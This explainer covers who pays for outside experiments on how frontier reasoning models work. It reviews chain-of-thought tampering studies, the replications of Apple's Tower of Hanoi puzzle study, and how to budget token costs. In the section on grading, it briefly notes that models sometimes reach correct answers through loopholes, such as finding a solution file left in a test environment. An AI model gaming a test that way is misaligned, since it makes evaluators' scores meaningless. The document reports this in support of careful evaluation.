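# Paying for public experiments on how frontier AI models reason

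## What are public experiments on model reasoning, and why do they cost money?

Public experiments on model reasoning are tests that people outside the AI companies run on language models to find out how the models reach their answers. University groups, non-profit institutes and government bodies run these experiments and publish their methods and results so that others can check them. The models they most want to study belong to a few companies that sell access, so researchers often have to pay before they can begin.

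In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, said that models that write out their reasoning get more answers right, but that what they write may not match what happens inside them, and that one can delete much of it without harm. Other researchers interpret the same evidence more generously, and more experiments are the obvious way to settle the matter.

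### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies bill for the use of their models by the token. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months of computing. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model no more than one year behind the best performance on a broad set of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An unchanged model can therefore stop qualifying as newer models outperform it.

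Most of the argument concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique in 2022, when users found that a model did better on simple logic and arithmetic if they asked it to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean.

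The model does all that trying-out in text, and somebody pays for the computing power to generate it. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, advises outside testers that higher effort generally improves performance and raises the cost, by amounts that vary with the subject.

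Outsiders usually reach a company's model through an API, a paid online connection that sends questions to the model and returns its answers. If a model is open-weight, its developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it and examine its internal workings. Some experiments test agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Software called a scaffold supplies the agent's tools, memory and instructions. A single agent task can require many separate calls to the model.

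### Three kinds of experiment

In the most familiar kind of experiment, researchers give a model controlled problems and score its answers. They pick problems with known solutions, change one feature at a time, and look for the point at which the score drops. Apple's researchers did this with puzzles in 2025. Others have added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems, which Bengio and colleagues report can lower a model's accuracy considerably. Mitchell's group found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts, so a good experiment of this kind also has to test how the model got its score. The only equipment researchers need is an API account and a reliable way to mark answers.

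An API, though, returns the output of a product. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a commercial system may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools to the model, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a result. For example, a system with a calculator attached is better at arithmetic than the model alone. They accept that a success on a closed system proves that some system can do the task, but they are much more doubtful about using closed systems to compare models or to explain why a model behaves as it does.

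A second kind of experiment studies the chain of thought itself. The usual method is to tamper with it and see whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine describes several cases:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall.
- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.
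- A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal causal effect on the answer.

These results make it risky to read a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. The text may still be useful, since models that produce it score higher.

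Work like this needs the actual reasoning text, which outsiders cannot get for the best-known commercial models. OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary of the reasoning that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary may help a mathematician follow the proof, but it is not much use for an experiment that involves deleting every other step and running the model again.

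The third kind examines the model's internal workings. Researchers record the numbers that pass through the network while it works on a problem, look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step, and sometimes change those numbers to see how the answer changes. They need the model's weights and computers large enough to run it. Michaelov and colleagues ask whether a closed model is sufficient for such work and answer "No". Even open weights are sometimes not enough, because finding out where a behaviour came from may also require the training data. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* gives the example of scientists at two universities and a cancer centre who used Olmo 3, a fully open model, and a search engine for very large collections of text to study how models reason about drug names.

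Shared facilities lower the price of this third kind. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart let researchers work on the internals of widely used open-weight models free of charge, although someone still pays for the machines.

Researchers therefore have reasons to use both open-weight and commercial models. Michaelov and colleagues advise using an open-weight model whenever the question allows it. But every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in models, especially the smaller open ones, may not carry over to the newest commercial products. Outsiders can study open-weight models more thoroughly, but the debate is often about commercial ones, so anyone who wants answers about both has to pay for experiments on both.

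### Where the money goes

Suppose a team wants to give 100 puzzles to three models, at two effort settings, with five attempts at each puzzle. That is already 3,000 answers, each with a chain of thought. The repeated attempts are hard to avoid because a model can give different answers to the same question even when its adjustable randomness is set to zero, since providers' systems introduce small variations.

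The final test is only part of the work. NAAIMES recommends small trial runs to catch faults, and separate sets of questions for adjusting the instructions and for producing the reported score. If a second model does the marking, people should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. They should also read transcripts, because models sometimes get the right answer through a loophole, such as finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. A published score can therefore require far more model use than the number of questions reported in the paper suggests, as well as a good deal of skilled labour.

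*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider list of what such work depends on: computing power, access to the models, test data, tools for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available over time. The last item is easy to leave out of a budget, but without it a team that can afford one experiment may be unable to repeat it six months later.

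### What makes an experiment public

Here, an experiment is public if people outside the developer run it and publish the methods and results for others to check. Being public does not guarantee that an experiment is independent. According to Adan and colleagues, independent evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can report their findings without undue influence from the developer or their equipment suppliers. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time.

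A 2025 joint exercise on AI agents shows why the ability to run the tests matters. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run any of the models. It is unknown whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the exercise alone.

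The form of the funding also matters. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the researcher's control for as long as it lasts. They count credits (free use of a company's model) as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about method in a single evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), evaluators have also proposed conditions on pay that depends on the outcome and on when an evaluator should step aside.

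A company testing its own model has an advantage over outside researchers, because its staff can see the weights, the raw reasoning and the training history. But Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, warned in a call for proposals that developers have reason to play down the risks of their models. Readers also see only what the company decides to release, and usually cannot rerun the test.

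Paid audits also differ from public experiments. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The board receives the full report, but the auditor may publish only a summary or a redacted version. Some places are starting to require such audits by law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. An auditor can uncover things no API customer would see. But audits check claims and compliance, so a firm could pass without anyone outside it learning anything about how its model solves a puzzle.

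### Why the expense recurs

A language model may behave differently from one year to the next, even if its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Results shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Companies also retire old models. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are gone, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Open-weight models are safer in this respect because researchers can keep a copy of the exact version they tested.

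New model releases raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. He may well be right, but a remark from a developer's employee can't replace rerunning the experiment, and someone has to pay for that.

Some of the repetition is wasteful. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that with each new model many laboratories separately examine the same basic things inside it, which he calls "costly and slow". Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* describes his answer, ARBOR, an open project where research groups publicly share the groundwork for studying how reasoning models work internally. Sharing can reduce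 duplicate work on each model, but last year's results may not hold for this year's model.

### Who could pay

Four kinds of organization can pay for these experiments. AI companies can give cash, or credits for using their models. Governments can fund research grants, shared computing facilities and public institutes that test models. Philanthropies can make grants to outside groups. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Researchers' own institutions, mostly universities, can pay salaries and provide computers.

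That leaves three questions about the money. How much does a sound experiment cost, and how much would it cost to keep repeating such experiments as models change? Who should pay, given that the companies with the most money also have the most at stake in the results? And how does the total compare with what society spends on other sciences and what the companies spend on building the models?

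## What did repeating Apple's puzzle experiments show?

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported that reasoning models solve small puzzles well but fail completely once the puzzles pass a certain size. Critics replied within days that the experiment was at fault. Over the next seven months other groups repeated parts of it, changing conditions such as the length of the answer or the tools the model could use. They confirmed a clear mistake in one of the puzzles and found several causes for the failures in another. The two sides still disagree about whether those count as failures of reasoning.

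### The original experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust, and they had doubts about the usual mathematics tests. Their models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. One possible reason is that the models had met the 2024 problems in training. The team therefore chose four puzzles with short rules and adjustable sizes:

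- **Tower of Hanoi:** the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. With n checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
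- **Blocks World:** the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. For comparison, the team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, R1's ordinary counterpart. They concentrated on Claude and DeepSeek because outsiders could read those models' chains of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked each move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move failed the attempt.

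The results fell into three ranges of puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero, although this happened at a slightly larger size for the reasoning models.

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got larger, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to use fewer, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

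Two further results strengthened the paper's case. The models still failed at about the same number of disks when the prompt included a complete recipe for the Tower of Hanoi, so finding the method cannot have been their only trouble. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi that needs 31 moves but failed a River Crossing that needs 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect this is because the web has few worked examples of the larger river puzzles. They concluded overall that these models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize, and that extra thinking has a limit.

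### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

Most of the later argument is about the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk once, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

Apple's team asked the models to write out every move. Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that each move takes about ten tokens, and the table below uses that figure. The last column gives the chance that a model writes a perfect list if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

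| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | effectively zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can fit the full list of moves for at most 12 disks. Errors cause failures with far fewer disks. If the model's accuracy per move falls from 99.9% to 99%, its chance of a perfect list for 8 disks falls from 77% to 8%. So a model can use the right method and still score close to zero. A failed attempt gets the same score whether the model had no method, ran out of room, or made an error while following a correct method.

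### Lawsen's objections and Apple's answer

Lawsen's comment appeared within days of Apple's paper, and Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen mainly argued that the models had reached their token limit. In the first version, Lawsen assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would fill the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where Apple saw the collapse. Readers pointed out that models do not work this way on large puzzles. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit.

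Lawsen then offered a different explanation, that the models cut their answers short to avoid writing out a tedious list. The evidence was a transcript from someone else's rerun, in which a model described the pattern and wrote that it would stop there. Cutting answers short probably accounts for some of the failures on large puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen says the budget was too small for enough attempts to give a solid statistical result. The trial does show that the models could state the method, but the puzzle is a standard exercise for beginners in programming, so a model could have recalled the program from its training data.

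Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version in November 2025. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, which eliminated the cases where the full solution could not fit in the model's output. They also reported that with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures) out of 255. Neither running out of room nor cutting the answer short explains an illegal move at that point.

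That answers the complaint about length better than the one about slips. A model that gets 2% of its moves wrong will make its first mistake at around move 50 on average, whether or not it understands the puzzle. But a constant slip rate does not fully explain why some attempts at 12 disks went wrong before move 50, while attempts at 10 disks ran past move 100.

To test how much chance contributed to the collapse, the team reran DeepSeek-R1 with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the choice of tokens, at zero. The model still collapsed and did slightly worse, with no successes at 8 disks, compared with 18.2% with the randomness on. Random token choice was therefore not the main cause. But the rerun could not rule out mistakes in the model's internal calculations, which can happen even without that randomness.

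The critics had also suggested that the Tower of Hanoi recipe didn't help because the models had already memorized it. The team therefore supplied a recipe for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi recipe leads straight to the solution, while the Checker Jumping recipe is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, which leaves the model most of the work of solving the puzzle.

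### Asking for a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), a group at the Spanish National Research Council in Madrid, tested the length explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new prompt from the resulting position, and repeated this to the end. They used between 3 and 10 disks and made ten attempts at each size.

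The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks upward even though no single answer was long, so answer length didn't fully explain the failures. The tokens it used per request rose with difficulty and then dropped, much as Apple had reported, so the drop wasn't unique to Apple's set-up. But ten attempts is a small sample, and a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

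The change also did nothing to prevent slips, because all 255 moves have to be legal whether the model writes them in one go or in many short batches. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute part of the failure to limits in the model's own abilities. Their design supports that if those limits include careless execution, but it does not show that the model had lost track of the plan.

The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and share a memory. This worked worse, with problems starting at 4 disks. In most attempts the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth endlessly, using a great many tokens. That looks more like a failure to plan than a careless error.

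### The river crossings that nobody could solve

The critics were right about River Crossing, where Apple's simulator had been failing models on impossible problems. Apple's team used a boat with two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for anything larger. Lawsen pointed out that with three seats the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a puzzle with k seats has a solution if k is at least 4 or if the number of pairs is no more than 2k − 1.

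Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revision. They said that a different boat size becomes optimal at that point, making the puzzle less suitable as a test of planning, but they did not call these cases unsolvable. They also argued that these cases mattered little because most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

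The Madrid results complicate that defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, which include the three-pair case. With four seats, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. These are simpler than their size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but they all follow this pattern. The model struggled most with five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of crossings work.

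The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a river puzzle is. Apple's team would accept some of this, since they had noticed that a model could solve a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle but fail a short river puzzle. But the failure at three pairs may have been specific to the models Apple tested, as it no longer looks true of reasoning models in general.

### Letting the models write programs

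Some critics accepted that the models' accuracy collapsed but disputed the cause. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, praised the study's rigour in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* but attributed its conclusion to features of the experiment. They proposed calling the result an "agentic gap". On that view, the next step is to give the models tools.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave Apple's puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and to their ordinary counterparts. They tested puzzle sizes from 3 to 13, with five attempts at each, under four conditions. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which a computer ran. In the third, it wrote program-like steps and worked through them itself. In the fourth, it had a scratchpad that let it save notes and continue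 its answer over up to five rounds.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, none of the four models solved 9 disks when answering directly. When they could write a program and have a computer run it, all four solved every size up to 13, five times out of five. When they had to carry out the program's steps themselves, they again failed at 9 disks, even with the scratchpad. The models could write a correct program but could not reliably execute one over hundreds of steps.

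Once they had Python, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models on this puzzle. So the test could not show that thinking helps, although Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models with tools consistently beat the others. The Blocks World results support that conclusion better. With Python, both reasoning models solved every size on all five attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on one attempt in five and ordinary Qwen 3 on two in five.

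There are reasons to doubt Song and colleagues' results on the other two puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 with Python scored four out of five on River Crossing at every size, including 7 to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but the larger puzzles have no solution with those boats. Either the boats were bigger than the paper states, or the marking accepted wrong answers. On Checker Jumping, every model failed every attempt in every condition. This is also surprising, because a short search program can solve the smallest cases almost instantly. There may have been a problem with the prompts or the marking here too.

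The direct answers on River Crossing are more useful. With three pairs, the four models succeeded once in 20 attempts. This agrees with Apple's result but not Madrid's, which makes it more likely that Apple and Madrid got different results because they used different models.

Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools in these tests. They compare it to a student complaining about having to do integration by hand when software could give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They are right that a Python interpreter changes what is being tested if the question is what a model can do within its own chain of thought. People who want to know whether a model can do a job will reasonably prefer the version with tools. Both experiments are fair, but much of the public argument came from using the result of one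 to answer the question the other was designed for.

### Moving one disk at a time

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) used the model as an agent that moved one disk per tool call, rather than giving it a tool that could solve the puzzle. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The model could also see its full history. It no longer had to remember where the disks were, and one illegal move could not end the attempt.

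If poor memory for positions or illegal moves had caused the collapse, this should have helped. Instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the solution in one go. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and often making the same choices again. At 8 disks, about 40% of the sequences that followed a return to an earlier position repeated previous sequences. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices became less like either player's, which suggests that the models were following fixed patterns that no longer suited the puzzle.

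This is the best evidence in the dispute for Apple's side, because copying errors do not explain it. A model can recover from a poor but legal move, and these models did not. But the study is small. Su and colleagues tried one puzzle, with up to 8 disks and a single run per model. They also used versions of the models without thinking, so it is a guess that the loops tell us how reasoning models behave, as they acknowledge.

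A month later another group reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, most of them at the company Cognizant, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. Their scaffold worked as follows:

1. Each call to the model received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the position after it.
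2. The scaffold threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other answer.
4. It passed the winning position to the next call, which started afresh without the history.

The voting does an enormous amount of work. Suppose the model gets each move right with probability p, the puzzle takes s moves, and an answer needs a lead of k votes. If there is one rival wrong answer at each step and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

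[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

When p = 0.999, the chance of getting through a million moves is effectively zero without voting (k = 1) and about 99.9% with a lead of three votes. The required lead grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of moves.

Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate for a single move stayed about the same as they added disks. A step in a large Tower of Hanoi is therefore no harder than a step in a small one, provided the model is given the strategy and the current position. The collapse in Apple's experiment must then come from having to carry out many steps in a row.

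The result does not fully support either side, because the model did not discover the strategy, and the scaffold kept track of the position and corrected mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution and had set aside the question of insight. Their success also helps to explain why the agents that moved one disk at a time failed. Both set-ups supplied the current position at every step, but the agent in the October study had to find its own route, carried a growing history, and had no voting process to correct its mistakes. Because the studies differ in several ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Rerunning the October agents with the strategy added and nothing else changed would be a cheap way to find out.

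### Collapse as accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a general explanation for such failures. They suggest that attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens matter for a language model's next one, is always slightly inaccurate. In their account, these small errors add up over a long, repetitive task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

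The simplest formula for accumulated slips, the one behind the last column of the table above, multiplies the same chance of success once for every token. Raju and Netrapalli report that it fits the data poorly, because the errors are related to one another. They derive this formula for accuracy instead:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). A model that succeeds 63% of the time at one length would then succeed 98% of the time at half that length and 22% of the time at double. If its slips were independent, those figures would be 80% and 40%. A steady build-up of related errors can therefore look like a sudden collapse even when the model's abilities don't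 change suddenly.

The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a puzzle with 10 disks. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's study, and the formula fitted the results.

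Their explanation also led to a practical prediction, which tests it better than a good fit to existing results does. If models fail because their attention goes to the wrong tokens, labelling each token should help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite a multiplication as a problem with polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

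The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches between methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted again when they forced the model to use one method. Their approach is reasonable, but it also shows that the account applies to a model carrying out a fixed procedure and explains little about how a model chooses one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, and an award of Google cloud credits paid for the computing. Raju and Netrapalli disclose both facts and have published their data.

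Shojaee and colleagues could accept nearly all of this and keep their conclusion. They count carrying out logical steps consistently as part of reasoning, so by their definition a model that cannot follow a procedure for 255 moves has a reasoning problem, whatever the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli think that a model given the procedure does not need to reason, so its errors are not reasoning errors. More experiments on the Tower of Hanoi will not settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning, not about what the model does. The evidence does more to weaken the claim that the models had hit a fundamental limit, since voting, labels and a Python interpreter each moved the point of failure a long way on at least some of the tasks.

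### Do the results hold for newer models?

Every model in these experiments dates from 2025 or earlier, and none is at the frontier by the end of 2026. So the claim by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that Apple had found a quirk of models that are now obsolete remains untested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on the three-pair river crossing, which the models Apple tested had mostly failed, slightly supports his claim, but its failure on the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks in the same study is evidence against it.

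A useful rerun would keep Apple's 25 attempts per puzzle size and leave out the impossible river crossings. Each current model would write out every move, then repeat the test with one change at a time, such as adding the strategy or asking for single moves. Much of the preparation is already done, since Apple's paper includes its prompts and the Madrid group and Song and colleagues have released their code. The main expense would be running the models, which cost about $11,000 for Raju and Netrapalli's 200,000 prompts.

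## How is the budget for one experiment worked out?

The cost of using models in an experiment depends on how many questions researchers ask, how many times they ask each one, and how much text the models read and write. Bills that researchers published in 2026 range from about $5 to about $50,000. Most leave out the researchers' time, which usually costs more than the models in a small study.

### The formula

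Companies that sell access through an API charge one price for input tokens, which are everything the researcher sends, and a higher price for output tokens, which are everything the model writes, including its chain of thought. They quote both prices per million tokens. For one model at one setting:

model bill = problems × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

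The token counts are averages for a single attempt. A team testing several models or settings repeats this calculation for each combination and adds up the results.

With reasoning models, most of the money usually goes on output. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) lists prices for five models, whose output tokens cost roughly three to eight times as much as their input tokens. The models in the paper also typically wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per problem, far more than an ordinary question contains.

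The model bill is only the first line of the budget:

total = model bill + grading + rented computers + failed and exploratory runs + people

Grading costs almost nothing when a short program can check the answer, as with a puzzle or a multiple-choice question. When answers need judgement, researchers pay for a second model, human graders, or both. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 web-search tasks. The 1,600 runs took 1,037 hours of computer time, and the evaluation took another 318, partly because two judge models reviewed the recorded steps and another model settled their disagreements. People then checked a sample of 946 answers.

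### A worked budget for the Tower of Hanoi

Suppose a team wants to repeat the Tower of Hanoi part of Apple's puzzle study on three current models. It uses ten puzzle sizes, from 3 to 12 disks, and makes 25 attempts at each size, as Apple did. That is 3 × 10 × 25 = 750 attempts. The budget also needs three assumptions:

- Each attempt uses 20,000 output tokens on average.
- All three models cost $50 per million output tokens, a round figure for an expensive frontier model.
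- Input is free.

The models then write 15 million tokens, and the bill is $750, or $1 per attempt.

The 20,000-token figure is a reasonable guess. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list of moves averages about 8,200 tokens across these ten sizes, which leaves nearly 12,000 for reasoning. If every attempt ran to the 64,000-token limit that Apple used, the models would write 48 million tokens, which would cost $2,400. The team should have that much available even if it expects to spend less, because it can't know in advance how many tokens the models will use.

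Input tokens add little to the cost here. If the rules and instructions take 500 tokens, 750 attempts use 375,000 input tokens, which cost $3.75 at $10 per million.

The price of the model matters far more. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model from March 2026, as $15 per million output tokens. Rodionov and colleagues paid $2.50 per million for Kimi K2 Thinking and $0.18 per million for gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models. The table shows what the same 750 attempts would cost at each price.

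| Price per million output tokens | 20,000 tokens per attempt | 64,000 tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (assumed, expensive frontier model) | $750 | $2,400 |
| $15 (GPT-5.4) | $225 | $720 |
| $4 (assumed, open-weight model) | $60 | $192 |
| $2.50 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | $37.50 | $120 |
| $0.18 (gpt-oss-120b) | $2.70 | $8.64 |

The assumed $4 for an open-weight model is cautious, since the open-weight models in these two price lists cost between $0.14 and $2.50. But if the team's question is about the newest commercial models, the cheapest row can't replace the most expensive one. A mixed study is often the sensible choice. With one model at $50 and two at $4, the bill at 20,000 tokens is $290, including $250 for the expensive model.

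### Why published bills differ so much

Studies that ask for short answers cost the least. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models decide loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priorities, with either an emotional story or neutral text attached. The emotional stories made almost no difference. The main experiment produced 16,564 usable replies for $5.35, or about three hundredths of a cent each. The average call used fewer than 600 tokens, including input and output, and most of the models were small or cheap. Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 13% of the calls but accounted for half the bill. Repeating all ten experiments in the paper would cost about $65. One attempt at the Tower of Hanoi in the worked example costs as much as 3,000 of the paper's calls.

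Long reasoning raises the price of an experiment even on cheap models. Rodionov and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material changes the length of a model's reasoning. They gave five models the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, in four ways: alone, paired with a second problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and as the second question in a chat. They put the cost of a full run on this benchmark at about $180.

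Their published token counts allow a rough check of the formula. If that run covered all four conditions twice, the reasoning tokens cost about $95 and the Shakespeare about $37, for a total of about $132. The counts leave out the final answers and the first question of each chat, which could explain much of the gap.

Token counts are hard to guess in advance. In the study, Qwen3.5-27B used 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of Olympiad mathematics problems when the prompt contained only the problem, but 16,415 when the problem came after the Shakespeare. Because this model's output tokens cost much more than its input tokens, the longer prompt lowered the cost per problem from about 4.5 cents to about 3.8, though it also made the model less accurate. A team that measured token use in one condition and applied that figure to the others would have budgeted wrongly.

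Hämmerl and colleagues limited their spending by allowing models 2,000 output tokens per problem. They tested models on 500 mathematics problems in each of 22 languages, so a model writes at most a million tokens per language, and its output in all 22 costs at most 22 times its price per million output tokens. The researchers wanted to try three versions of the prompt, but they used all three only with the cheaper open-weight models. Using one version with the commercial and more expensive open-weight models reduced the estimated cost from about $2,400 to $962.

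The multilingual estimate seems to use the wrong price for Claude Haiku 4.5. Hämmerl and colleagues assume $16 per million output tokens, which makes the model their largest expense at $352. Chun and Elkins paid $2.72 for 2,160 calls to the same model. At $16 per million, the output alone would have cost them about $5.70 if its replies were of average length. A price of $5 would fit their bill much better and would reduce the multilingual estimate to about $720.

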